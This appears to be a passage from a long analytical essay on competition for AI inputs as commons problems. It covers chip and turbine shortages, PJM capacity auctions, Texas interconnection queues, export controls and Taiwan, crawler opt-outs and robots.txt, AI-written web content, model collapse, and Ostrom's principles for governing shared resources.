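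TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the world's advanced chips, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. These few companies can charge high prices and influence which developers grow fastest. This is a problem of market power, which calls for more suppliers or stricter competition law.

The shortage of gas turbines, which both power companies and data centres want, shows how long such shortages can last. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a study for New Jersey's utility regulator, cites an estimate that orders worldwide had reached 110 gigawatts at the end of 2025, when manufacturers could build only 60 to 70. Gas plants due in 2026 and 2027 cost at most about $1,400 per kilowatt, but the cost of a new plant has since risen to about $3,000 by some estimates. Manufacturers are expanding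 cautiously because they fear that demand won't last.

Buying chips can still be a social dilemma. Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth 100, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their combined spending on chips. At equilibrium each spends 25 and has an even chance of winning, so its expected profit is 50 − 25 = 25. If both spent only 5, each would expect a profit of 45, but either could then gain by spending more. The waste comes from competition for the prize, as it does in Gan's contest. An agreement to buy fewer chips would help the two developers but could leave their customers with worse products.

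### How a capacity auction spreads the cost

PJM Interconnection runs the electricity grid for about 67 million people in 13 American states and Washington, DC. It pays power plants to promise that they will be available when demand is high, and it sets the price of this "capacity" by auction:

1. PJM forecasts the highest demand in the year that the auction covers. Utilities report the large new users they expect, and most future data centres enter the forecast this way.
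2. PJM adds a reserve large enough that it should have to cut off customers only about once in ten years.
3. PJM draws a curve showing what it will pay. The price is at its maximum if supply is 99 percent of the requirement or less, half the maximum at 101.5 percent, and zero at 106 percent.
4. Plants offer capacity at the lowest price they will accept. PJM takes the cheapest offers first until it reaches the curve, then pays every accepted plant the same price.
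5. The companies that supply homes and businesses pay for the capacity, roughly in proportion to their customers' use at peak times, and pass the cost on in bills.

Suppose the capacity requirement is 100 GW, plants offer 101.5 GW, and the maximum price is $400 per megawatt (MW) per day. The price is then $200, and the capacity costs $7.4 billion a year. If data centres add 2.5 GW to the requirement and no new plants appear, the price rises to almost $400 and the annual cost to $14.7 billion. The data centres account for about 2.4 percent of the requirement, so they pay about $0.4 billion. Everyone else pays about $7 billion more than before for the same plants.

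The real auctions have behaved much like this. Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, recalculated three of them without the new data centres.

| Year starting in June | Price per MW per day | Capacity bought × price | Increase in revenue due to data centres | Increase in capacity bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | Not estimated | Not estimated |
| 2025 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | 174% | 1.7% |
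| 2026 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | 82% | 0.7% |
| 2027 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | 66% | 1.0% |
| 2028 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | About 62% | Not yet estimated |

The last increase comes from the monitor's early estimate, reported in July in *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (Howland, 2026). The estimate attributes to data centres 38 percent of the latest auction's cost and $29.4 billion, or 46 percent, of the cost of the last four. These figures compare each auction with what would have happened without data centres, so they don't show what data centres themselves paid.

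For a household that needs 3 kilowatts of capacity, the supplier would have paid about $32 for the year starting in June 2024 and would pay about $356 for the year starting in June 2028. Not every supplier faces the full increase. According to PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026), $16.4 billion overstates the cost to customers because some suppliers own plants or have contracts outside the auction.

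### Higher bills and thinner reserves

Higher bills alone don't make this a commons problem. Most of the extra $7 billion in the example is a transfer from customers to the owners of existing plants. Buyers in any market raise prices for one another, and a higher price is useful if it leads someone to produce more.

PJM's prices have attracted little new supply so far. The July 2026 auction drew only 525 MW from new plants and upgrades, and PJM fell 6,831 MW short of its requirement. Lahvis and colleagues cite an estimate by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, that only 7 percent of the $163 billion in capacity payments expected through 2033 would support new supply. Builders are also waiting for turbines and permits. In one study, new gas projects took an average of 7.4 years to go from application to connection agreement.

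The reserve is much closer to a common-pool resource. Each new data centre uses up some of the margin that protects everyone on the grid, and PJM has traditionally bought the same level of reliability for all its customers. For the year starting in June 2028, it has a reserve of 14.7 percent instead of the 20 percent it wanted. PJM says this doesn't necessarily mean it will have to cut anyone off, but it will operate at greater risk.

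PJM and the federal regulator sharpened this trade-off by introducing a temporary price cap after Pennsylvania's governor complained. The monitor estimated that the cap saved customers $13.1 billion over two auctions, according to Utility Dive. But the cap also limits the reward for building new plants, and PJM (2026) acknowledges that it doesn't solve the underlying imbalance between supply and demand.

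Customers can also pay for data centres that never open, because the auction relies on a demand forecast. In the summer of 2025, large new users in two PJM zones drew 12 to 14 percent more power than expected, while those forecast in three other zones never appeared. The monitor wants new data centres to bring their own generation. According to the American Public Power Association, the monitor says this would limit or eliminate the effect of these uncertain forecasts on other customers.

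### Why cheap queues fill up

Before a large user can connect to a grid, engineers have to study how the connection would affect the rest of the system. If applying is cheap, a developer has good reason to apply for several sites and build on whichever is approved first. Each request takes up engineers' time, and a withdrawal can force them to redo studies for other applicants, but the developer that caused the delay bears little of it.

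Suppose a place in the queue is worth $10 million to a 100 MW project if it is eventually built, and nothing otherwise. The table shows how likely the project must be to get built for applying to be worthwhile.

| Cost of applying | Lowest chance of building at which it pays to apply |
|---|---|
| $100,000 fee | 1% |
| $5 million deposit, fully refundable, with $400,000 in interest | 4% |
| $5 million deposit, of which a developer that withdraws loses 80%, ignoring interest | 29% |

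The refund terms therefore matter more than the size of the deposit. A large company can easily afford to lock up $5 million for a year if it will get the money back.

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, had more than 1,800 projects in its queue by August 2026. Together they requested 474 GW, about 90 percent of it for data centres. According to POWER's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026), the total was more than five times the grid's record demand of 91 GW, set in July.

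A 2025 state law, Senate Bill 6, already aimed to reduce speculative requests. It requires users of 75 MW or more to disclose similar requests elsewhere in Texas, control their site and make a financial commitment before ERCOT studies the project. To enter ERCOT's first group study, most large projects had to post $50,000 per MW by 24 July, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). Under a draft rule, a project that withdrew would get back only 20 percent of the deposit left after paying the utility's costs. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) describes strong opposition to that limit.

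On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre in the queue. ERCOT immediately paused the group study and stopped approving connections for data centres of 75 MW or more. In September, Abbott also halted their environmental permits. According to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*, the state resumed permits in mid-November, but there was no public sign by 28 November that the grid pause had ended.

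ERCOT's sorting of the projects in September suggests that most of the queue was far from ready.

| ERCOT's decision | Projects | Requested power |
|---|---|---|
| First tier, "base load" (conditional) | 204 | 66.4 GW |
| Second tier, "studied load" | 158 | 127.9 GW |
| Excluded from the first study | 373 | 302.2 GW |

The first tier has only about 13 percent of the power in this list, but that would still equal almost three quarters of the grid's record demand. An excluded project isn't necessarily speculative, and the sorting can't show how many projects the deposit discouraged. A pause is less selective than a deposit because it delays serious projects along with speculative ones.

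PJM had a similar problem with requests to connect power plants. It handled them in order of arrival until speculative requests overwhelmed the system in the late 2010s. It now studies projects in groups and requires larger deposits as they advance. Lahvis and colleagues report that projects totalling about 44 GW have advanced through two transitional rounds, while 811 projects totalling 220 GW applied to the first full round. Developers are still applying despite the deposits, but it's too early to tell how many of these plants they will build.

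### Making new users bring power or accept interruptions

PJM's board wants to make spare capacity excludable. Under its July 2026 plan, large users that connect after 1 June 2027 without arranging new capacity would lose power before other customers when supplies run short. PJM would also leave some of this demand out of future auctions so that the demand no longer raised everyone's price. A data centre that lost power for 20 hours a year would give up only 0.2 percent of its running time, which could be worth accepting to connect years earlier.

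Texas has taken a similar approach. Senate Bill 6 requires utilities, during forced outages, to cut off non-critical large users that connected after 2025. Once regulators define the emergency criteria, ERCOT will also be able to order data centres with their own backup power to reduce demand before an outage is necessary.

PJM also plans to buy 6.8 GW of new capacity under contracts that guarantee a price for 15 years. It would charge each area according to its expected growth in demand between 2026 and 2028. New Jersey accounts for 10 to 12 percent of PJM's peak demand but a much smaller share of the expected growth, so it would pay less than under the usual method.

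This would put the cost closer to the users who cause it, but households could still pay, because PJM would spread the cost across all users in the area unless a state directed it to new data centres. *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* (Howland, 2026) reports PJM's view that the plan depends on states protecting their retail customers. A data centre could also close long before a 15-year contract ended.

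Deposits have changed which projects get studied. The rules on self-supply and curtailment are too new to have lowered electricity bills, and nobody has tested whether operators will cut power to a large data centre before a neighbourhood.

### Water, air and public information

A water company can meter a data centre's supply, charge for it and cut it off. Piped water therefore becomes a commons problem only when the price is too low or the company can't refuse a large customer in a drought. Groundwater is harder to protect. Texas, for example, generally lets landowners pump the water under their land, subject to local limits, so one landowner's pumping can lower the water level in a neighbour's well.

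Carbon dioxide from a gas plant in Texas affects people everywhere, so a state that cuts its emissions shares the benefits with everyone else. A limit on data centers in one state may also push construction to another. New York began a year-long halt on data center projects in July, according to IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections*.

Solving one of these problems can make another worse. The Texas grid pause doesn't apply to data centres that generate all their own power, so developers have a reason to install gas turbines on site. The turbines avoid straining the grid but pollute the local air. Cooling with air instead of water saves water but usually takes more electricity. Regulators who look only at electricity or only at water could therefore encourage the wrong design.

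They also need information that companies are reluctant to publish. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that 95 percent of the projects in the Texas audit answered its questions privately. ERCOT then asked the developers of more than 400 projects for permission to publish their answers, and only six projects had agreed by 3 December. A company that publishes its answers risks attracting protesters or helping competitors, while the public gets most of the benefit. ERCOT has since offered to publish only a project's county, not its exact location. But the state won't name the projects that refuse, so companies lose little by not agreeing.

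### Export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, though it has changed the rules several times. The policy is meant to exclude China. Selling more chips would earn Nvidia more money, but it would also help China catch up with the United States in AI. A quota on chip use would not settle which country should be ahead.

The countries that withhold supplies face a social dilemma, though. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, and Japan supplies other essential equipment. Suppose three supplier countries each lose 2 in sales by joining a ban, and each gains 3 in security if all of them join. Each then gets 1, and none would gain by leaving if that only restored its own sales. But if a country that left could also capture 2 in sales that the others had given up, it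 would get 2 and leave each of them with −2. The group would then need a way to compensate or penalise its members.

The controls create a commitment problem between the United States and China of the kind Powell described, in which a concession makes the other side stronger. Washington could offer chips in return for a limit on AI development, but it couldn't take back what China had learned from using them. China couldn't be sure that the supply would continue, so it has a reason to build its own chip industry whatever Washington offers.

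Export controls on chips could make war less likely by slowing China's rise. They could also make it more likely by convincing China that it will soon fall far behind, since a state is most tempted to attack when it is still strong but expects a sudden decline. Which effect is larger depends on how decisive each government thinks AI will be and how quickly China can make its own chips.

### Would the chip supply make war over Taiwan more likely?

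Some people hope that Taiwan's chip industry works as a "silicon shield" against the conflict that Rendall and colleagues fear, because a war would cut off chips that China needs too. Export controls may weaken that deterrent by reducing the supply of chips that China would lose in a war.

Suppose Taiwan's chips are worth 10 to the United States and 6 to China. A blockade that stopped production would cost China 6, and China would accept that loss only if it valued each unit of American loss at more than 0.6. If controls reduced what China gets from these chips to 2, that threshold would fall to 0.2. China could gain from stopping the factories without capturing them.

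Even if China values America's loss as highly as a gain of its own, it gains at most 8 in the example, so it still wouldn't attack if the war's other harms to it exceeded 8. A real war could bring sanctions, enormous casualties and a conflict with a nuclear-armed power. China's claim to Taiwan is also much older than the AI race and doesn't depend on chips. If China did capture the factories, it would probably struggle to run them without foreign machines, materials and engineers.

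Given these replies, a war fought mainly for chips is unlikely. But chips could still tip a close decision, especially if Chinese leaders believed that America's lead in AI would soon become permanent. Building chip factories outside Taiwan would reduce what a blockade could achieve, but might also make other countries less willing to defend Taiwan.

### Losses that can and can't be repaired

More than 200 people died after a winter storm in February 2021 caused grid failures that left millions of Texans without power, many for days. But operators restored the grid, and the state could change its rules before the next winter. Regulators can also correct a badly designed auction, charge data centres more or disconnect them. Drained aquifers and carbon emissions are much harder to reverse, although data centres are only one cause of each.

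Electricity shortages may slow the AI race a little. A limit that slowed every developer equally would resemble the common rule in Gan's model. But developers can generate their own power or build in another country, so a shortage on one grid is more likely to change where they build than to slow them down.

A war over Taiwan could destroy most of the world's capacity to make advanced chips and bring two nuclear powers into direct conflict. Unlike grid operators, the leaders involved might not get a chance to correct a mistake. The most dangerous part of the competition for compute, chips and electricity is therefore the part least like a commons problem, and better electricity pricing would not prevent it.

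## The web as a data commons

Developers also compete for text. Much of the text used to train language models comes from web pages. Copying a page doesn't use it up, so a thousand companies can train on the same encyclopedia article.

Copying can still use up resources the web depends on. Crawlers, the programs that collect pages automatically, take up server capacity. Chatbots that answer from those pages can reduce the visits that pay for publishing. Some people may then stop writing in public or put their work behind a login. As AI text spreads on the web, developers also find it harder to collect text that people wrote.

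| | Text already online | Server capacity | New public writing | A mostly human-written web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is use rival? | No | Yes, when servers are busy | No | Yes. Each AI page dilutes the mix |
| Can anyone exclude users? | Only with logins or blocks | Yes, if the site can recognise crawlers | Not if the writing stays open | No. Anyone can publish |
| Does restraint benefit others who would rather not restrain themselves? | Copying alone needs no restraint | Yes. Slower crawling leaves room for readers | Yes. People who contribute help those who don't | Yes. A site saves money with AI text, and others have to sort it |
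| Enforcement, or a quarrel over power? | A quarrel over payment | Rate limits and fees cure most of it | Payment helps, but no rule can make people write | Labels would help if people used them honestly |

### What crawlers cost Wikimedia

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, gives its content away but has to pay for its servers. Its employees Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025) reported in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* that the bandwidth used to download images, videos and other files had grown by 50 percent since January 2024, largely because of bots, which made up about 35 percent of page views but at least 65 percent of the most expensive traffic.

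The difference comes from caching. When someone requests a page, a nearby data centre keeps a copy for the next reader. A thousand requests for one popular article may reach the core data centre only once, while a thousand requests for different obscure articles may all reach it. People tend to request the same popular articles, but crawlers also request the obscure ones. By Wikimedia's figures, the average bot page view creates about three and a half times as much expensive traffic as the average human one.

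A Wikipedia volunteer replied that Wikimedia was partly to blame because it had offered no bulk download of its media files for over a decade, so even a considerate company had no better way to collect them than crawling. Mueller answered that crawlers also scraped material that Wikimedia offered in bulk, probably because companies prefer a tool that works on every site.

*Mining the commons* criticizes AI companies that crawl Wikipedia for free and leave its donors to pay for it. Wikimedia now asks crawlers to download media files at no more than 25 megabits per second. If the average file were 5 megabytes, copying all 144 million files at that speed would take more than seven years. The limit protects the servers but also makes it harder for volunteers to copy the collection and start an independent version, which Wikimedia's principles allow anyone to do.

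### Fewer visits and fewer questions

Search engines also crawl heavily, but they send readers to the sites they crawl. Cloudflare, whose network handles traffic for many websites, compares the number of pages each company's crawlers fetch with the number of visitors its services send. The table combines Search Engine Journal's summary of the 2025 data with figures from the *GEO Data Report, October 2026* (2026), which the search-marketing vendor SEOmator compiled from Cloudflare's data.

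| Pages crawled per visitor sent | 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25,000 to 100,000 in the second half | 484 |
| OpenAI | Up to 3,700 | More than 484 |
| Perplexity, an AI search company | Generally below 400 | 4,049 |
| Google search | 3 to 30 | Not given |

These ratios mostly reflect what the crawlers are for. Training accounted for about 80 percent of AI crawling in the year to August 2025, according to PPC Land, and a training crawler cannot send visitors to a site. The 2026 figures are also distorted because ChatGPT's links stopped showing sites where visitors came from. The ratios are better evidence that training brings sites no readers than that one company behaves worse than another.

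The programming site Stack Overflow is an example of how public writing can decline. According to PPC Land, its users posted 17,938 questions in December 2024, 3,314 in December 2025 and 1,442 in July 2026, 99.3 percent below the March 2014 peak. AI can't explain the whole decline, because questions peaked long before generative AI, as Poleg shows in *Questions Humans Still Ask*.

*Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023) estimated that ChatGPT had reduced posting on Stack Overflow by 15.6 percent by June 2023. To isolate this effect, the study compared Stack Overflow with its Russian and Chinese counterparts and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was a weaker substitute.

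Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, classified 54,600 Stack Overflow questions by difficulty. In the three years after ChatGPT's release, the share of basic questions fell from 33 to 7 percent, while the share of advanced ones rose from 15 to 54 percent. Easy questions disappeared mainly from topics the site already covered well, so the drop in total questions overstates the loss. But the number of advanced questions has fallen too. Even if the entire rise in their share had happened in 2025, the drop in total questions would have left about a third fewer advanced ones.

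A programmer who asks a chatbot gets a quick answer that nobody else can find later. Publicly posted answers are a small example of an undersupplied public good, and AI companies also lose from the shortage because they train coding models on those answers.

Posting hasn't fallen everywhere. After ChatGPT's launch, posts in Reddit communities that answer factual questions rose by about 5 percent relative to other communities, according to *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026). The rise wasn't statistically significant, but the data rule out a fall of more than 3.4 percent in the main period studied.

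### How crawler opt-outs work

A site's owner can object to crawling in robots.txt, a public text file in a format that dates from 1995.

1. A crawler requests the file from the top level of the site.
2. It looks for rules under its own name, such as GPTBot for OpenAI's training crawler. If there are none, it uses the rules for all crawlers.
3. It skips the pages that those rules disallow.

Nothing forces a crawler to follow a site's robots.txt file. The Rio Times' *How Publishers Can Protect Content From AI* explains that, under the internet standard for the file, its rules are not a form of access authorisation. The rules also identify crawlers by name, not by purpose, so an owner who wants to appear in search results but not in training data has to know the name of every AI crawler.

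Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Consent in Crisis*, audited 14,000 web domains behind three large public collections of training text. They used archived copies of each site's robots.txt file and terms of service from 2016 to April 2024. The table shows how much text came from sites that completely barred at least one of a set of crawlers, including those run by five AI developers and two nonprofit archives.

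| Source of the text | 2023 | April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All sites | About 1% | 5–7% |
| The largest sites | Under 3% | 20–33% |
| News sites among the largest | 3% | Nearly 45% |

A site counts as restricted here even if it barred only OpenAI, so no single company lost access to this much text. Among the largest sites in one collection, those that barred OpenAI supplied 26 percent of the text, while those that barred Meta supplied 4 percent. Terms of service were stricter. They restricted 45 percent of the whole collection and often contradicted the site's robots.txt file.

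Large publishers now distinguish more carefully between letting AI companies train on their content and letting them cite it. ECO's *Proibido treinar, permitido citar. A estratégia de 70 publishers face à IA* (2026) reports that, of 70 publishers surveyed by the consultancy FT Strategies in November, 39 blocked OpenAI's training crawler, GPTBot, but only 16 blocked the OpenAI crawler that lets ChatGPT cite them. None completely blocked Google's search crawler, because doing so would remove them from Google's results.

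### Blocks, payments and courts

Site owners can also block crawlers at their servers. Cloudflare announced that from 15 September 2026 its default settings would allow search crawling but block training crawlers and AI agents on pages with advertisements, according to Digiday's *Declared ‘good bots,’ mixed-use crawlers, gray scrapers*. These defaults matter because about a fifth of the web runs through Cloudflare and many site owners never change their settings.

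Some scrapers get around such blocks by pretending to be people. One account tried to open about a million *Financial Times* articles in eight hours from roughly 700,000 internet addresses, according to Digiday's *The transatlantic push to rein in stealth bots is gathering pace*. Publishers are lobbying for an American bill, the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, that would require crawlers to identify themselves, and for a similar law in Britain.

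Robots.txt also does not reliably restrict AI assistants. Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Perplexity state that their assistants may bypass the file because a person triggered the request, according to Press Gazette's *Publisher coalition urges tech giant AI assistants to respect blocks*. Anthropic states that its assistant obeys it.

Some publishers sell access instead. The *Financial Times* licensed its work to OpenAI in 2024, and the British newspaper group Reach has a deal with Amazon that pays according to use. Wikimedia sells high-volume access through its Enterprise service. *terms.txt* (2026) proposes a common protocol for consent and payment, since robots.txt was never designed for licensing.

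The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, is working on a clearer vocabulary for such preferences. Site owners could attach it to their pages through robots.txt or the headers that accompany a page. The IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* page listed August 2026 as the target for a proposed standard. That month's draft, *AI Preference Vocabulary* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), still carried a warning that it did not reflect the group's consensus. Members had removed disputed terms about search and AI output, and they aren't designing any means of enforcement.

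The law is unsettled too. In December 2025, an American judge dismissed a claim that OpenAI had illegally circumvented an access control by ignoring the publisher Ziff Davis's robots.txt file. The judge compared the file to a "keep off the grass" sign. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?* (2025) notes that the decision concerns a single statute, so other claims, such as trespass, remain open. In Germany the file is legally enforceable, with exceptions for scientific research, according to *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025).

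According to the European Publishers Council's *AI Cannot Build Its News Services at Journalism’s Expense* (2026), an adviser to the European Union's highest court sided with publishers on several points in November 2026. He concluded that publishing an article freely doesn't amount to consent for chatbots to use it, and that AI services must not get around paywalls or bot blocks. The council represents publishers, and his opinion doesn't bind the court.

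Britain's competition authority has ordered Google to let publishers keep their articles out of its AI search features. Publishers are included unless they opt out, and Google doesn't disclose how many readers those features send them, so they can't judge what they would lose by leaving. Digiday's *Google’s AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can’t safely use* reports that many in the industry expect few publishers to opt out.

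### Protection or enclosure

When publishers enforce opt-outs by blocking access, open text becomes a toll good, which its owner can keep from people who don't pay. That can preserve the incentive to write it. But blocking a researcher who would never have paid denies them the text without earning the publisher anything.

Nonprofit archives have already lost access to parts of the web. Many developers train on Common Crawl's copies of the web, but 68.6 percent of the 70 publishers in FT Strategies' sample blocked it, more than blocked any other organisation. Longpre and colleagues note that more than 10,000 research articles reportedly cite Common Crawl. Large AI companies can buy licences to replace what they lose, but universities and small developers often can't. Small publishers are also in a weak position, because they lack the lawyers to negotiate licences and the engineers to fight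 disguised crawlers.

Crawlers that obey opt-outs lose text that disguised crawlers still take, so a voluntary system puts honest crawlers at a disadvantage. The system may also lower the quality of the text that honest crawlers can still collect. In *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025), 96.4 percent of reputable news sites had a valid robots.txt file, compared with 73.8 percent of misinformation sites.

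Publishers also have a collective action problem. If ten of them report the same event and one blocks a chatbot, the chatbot can answer from the other nine, and the publisher that blocked it loses any readers a citation would have brought. An AI company has no strong reason to pay publishers unless most of them block it together.

Websites could avoid most of the enclosure by charging for heavy use of their servers and leaving the text free. Wikimedia, for example, could offer free bulk copies to everyone and charge companies that want fast, continuous access. This suits an encyclopedia that depends on donations much better than a newspaper, which needs to replace lost advertising and subscription revenue as well as pay for its servers.

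### How much of the web AI writes

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that in August 2026 about 24 percent of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots going back to 2019 and ran them through AI detectors. They corrected for the detectors' mistakes using texts of known origin and pages from before 2022, when AI text was rare.

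The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. It was 27.5 percent on the least connected sites, such as those of small businesses, 11.6 percent on the most central ones, and about 6 percent on American government and university sites. A developer that favours well-known sources will therefore collect much less AI text than these averages suggest.

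Estimates for new pages can be far higher. *DeGenTWeb* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Ahrefs, a search-marketing company, whose title gives the share of new pages that include AI content as 74 percent. That isn't comparable with the 24 percent figure, which covers old pages as well as new ones. Both figures may include pages that a person wrote and then asked a chatbot to improve.

### Training on earlier models' output

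Model collapse is the loss of quality that can occur when models train on text from earlier models. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues popularized the idea in a 2024 *Nature* paper. They trained successive versions of a small language model, each on the previous version's output. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval architecture with a list of jackrabbits.

A simpler case shows why. Suppose a model only has to learn the average length of human sentences. The first model estimates it from a batch of human text, with an expected squared error of 1. The second model learns only from a batch of the same size written by the first. It adds its own sampling error to the first model's error, so its expected squared error is 2. If each later model learns only from the one before it, the tenth model's expected squared error is 10.

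Now suppose every model trains on all the text so far, starting with the human batch. The tenth batch is a tenth of the total, so its sampling error shifts the estimate a tenth as much as the first batch's did and adds 1/100 as much to the expected squared error. The total error is the first batch's contribution multiplied by 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) takes its name from this limit.

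| Generation | Trained only on the previous model's text | Trained on all text so far | Same amount of text, all written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 | 0.01 |

Keeping the human text therefore prevents the runaway error, as *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) also argues. But the tenth model is less accurate than the first, even though it has ten times as much text. If the added text had been new human text, the error would have fallen to a tenth of the first model's.

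The example assumes that models make only random mistakes. If human sentences averaged 20 words, AI sentences averaged 24, and a quarter of the training text came from AI, the estimate of average length would settle at 21 words however much text a developer collected. This bias helps explain the more pessimistic result in *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), where the damage persists unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero.

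The dispute is partly about what counts as collapse. *Position* (2025) distinguishes models whose errors grow without limit from models that are merely worse than they would have been with human data alone. The second outcome is more plausible for the web, because old pages don't disappear when AI writes new ones. According to *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), even 1 percent real data changes the outcome.

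Developers can also filter text, buy it, or rely on archives from before 2022, though those archives contain nothing about later events. Synthetic text can help, as when Chinese developers train on answers from stronger American models. The likely result is slower improvement and more expensive data, which is a real loss but not a catastrophe.

### From web crawling to safety races

The commons account fits the web well. Crawlers shift costs onto sites they depend on, people stop adding to a public record they still use, and researchers can measure both. Bargaining theory better explains the lawsuits. A publisher and an AI company would both save legal fees by agreeing on a licence, but they may disagree about what a court would award because the company knows how it used the articles and the publisher usually doesn't. This is Fearon's private information problem. The commitment problem is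 much weaker because courts can enforce a signed licence.

The most useful lesson for safety races is that voluntary rules can weaken when they stop benefiting both sides. Robots.txt worked for years without enforcement, while search engines gained from sites' cooperation and sites gained readers. Once training crawlers took text without sending readers back, more sites refused them, and some companies looked for exceptions. Competition put Anthropic's pledge to pause under similar strain. The disguised crawlers also show that penalties depend on knowing who broke the rule, and the same would be true of a secret training run.

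The comparison between the web and AI races fails for the most dangerous cases. A publisher that distrusts AI companies can put up a paywall, but a country cannot shut out a catastrophe that begins elsewhere. The web is also deteriorating slowly enough for people to measure the damage, try a remedy and change it if it fails. Publishers do not have to fear that a rival with better data will conquer them, so the web offers little evidence about how states would behave if they believed that AI was about to give one of them lasting power.

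## Rules that preserved shared resources, applied to AI

Robots.txt became much less effective once crawlers stopped sending readers back to the sites they copied. But people have run some pastures, fisheries and irrigation ditches under shared rules for centuries. Political scientists have studied what those rules have in common, and several writers want to apply their findings to AI.

### Hardin's pasture and Ostrom's reply

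In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, the biologist Garrett Hardin (1968) made the pessimistic case by imagining a pasture open to everyone. Suppose an extra animal is worth 1 unit to its owner and does 3 units of damage, which ten herders share equally. The owner gains 0.7 and the group as a whole loses 2, so every herder keeps adding animals until the pasture fails. Hardin saw two ways out, which were private property and "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", meaning rules that people choose together and then have to obey.

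Hardin's "The Tragedy of the Commons" opens with the nuclear arms race, quoting two scientists who thought neither side could escape it through science and technology alone. The arms race doesn't fit the essay's example of a shared pasture well, because each side's weapons threaten the other more than they use up anything the two share.

Many officials concluded from Hardin that only an outside authority could save a commons. Ostrom replied in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (1998) that a large number of field studies had found users doing it themselves. Unlike Hardin's pasture, many real ones have rules. *Governing the Commons* (Ostrom 1990) describes a 1517 rule in the Swiss village of Törbel that let no citizen send more cows to the shared mountain pasture than he could feed through the winter. Villagers were still enforcing it more than four centuries later.

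Government control often did worse than local management. In the 1950s and 1960s, many developing countries nationalised land and water but lacked the staff to manage them. The old local rules lost their legal force, so the resources became open to everyone. In a study of more than 100 irrigation systems in Nepal, farmers who ran their own crude systems of mud, rock and sticks grew more than those using modern systems run by government agencies. Ostrom acknowledged that some groups never stopped overusing their resource.

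### Ditches in the Taos Valley

The acequias of the Taos Valley in New Mexico are a long-lived example. An acequia is both an irrigation ditch and the association of farmers who share it. Spanish-speaking settlers dug the first ones in the valley more than two centuries ago.

Farmers at the top of a ditch could easily take too much water and leave none for those below. To prevent this, the members elect a ditch boss, the *mayordomo*, who decides whose turn it is to open a gate. Members with more land get more water but owe more labour when everyone cleans the ditch in spring. In a drought the rule changes so that each member gets enough to survive.

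Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, explain why monitoring takes the farmers so little effort. The farmers water one section of land before moving to the next, so neighbours waiting for water can see anyone who takes it out of turn. Acequias, the farmers' irrigation associations, can take disputes with each other to court, and agreements from more than 100 years ago still shape how some of them share water. State law recognises the associations as local governments, which gives their rules legal force.

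### Eight principles and how well they held

Ostrom first looked for specific rules that all successful groups shared, but the rules varied too much from place to place, so she identified eight broader principles. Cox and colleagues tested these on 77 cases from published studies, splitting three of the principles in two. The table gives success rates calculated from their counts.

| Principle | Success rate where groups met it | Success rate where they didn't |
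|---|---|---|
| 1. Everyone knows who may use the resource | 79% | 8% |
| Everyone knows where the resource begins and ends | 71% | 36% |
| 2. The rules fit local conditions | 80% | 0% |
| Users' benefits match what they contribute | 92% | 10% |
| 3. Most users can help change the rules | 74% | 27% |
| 4. Someone monitors the resource and its users | 76% | 14% |
| The monitors are users or answer to them | 96% | 20% |
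| 5. Penalties start small and grow with repeated or serious breaches | 65% | 25% |
| 6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | 76% | 25% |
| 7. Governments let users make their own rules | 68% | 30% |
| 8. Local groups belong to larger ones that handle wider problems | 68% | 36% |

Each row covers only the cases with enough information, between 22 and 63. The rates don't show that adopting a principle would rescue a failing group, because successful groups may find it easier to meet the principles. In one study of 95 community forests in India, those with guards were in worse condition, probably because villagers hired guards when a forest was already in trouble. Other researchers argue that trust matters more than formal rules, or that outside markets can undo a system that worked well in isolation.

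The eighth principle, nested groups, narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Cox and colleagues left open whether the principles hold at larger scales, since they studied only community systems. AI governance needs nested groups and has to work at a larger scale than a community.

### Talking, fining and choosing the fines

Laboratory experiments can separate the effects of some of these rules. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) asked in *Covenants with and without a Sword* whether people can make credible commitments without an outside enforcer.

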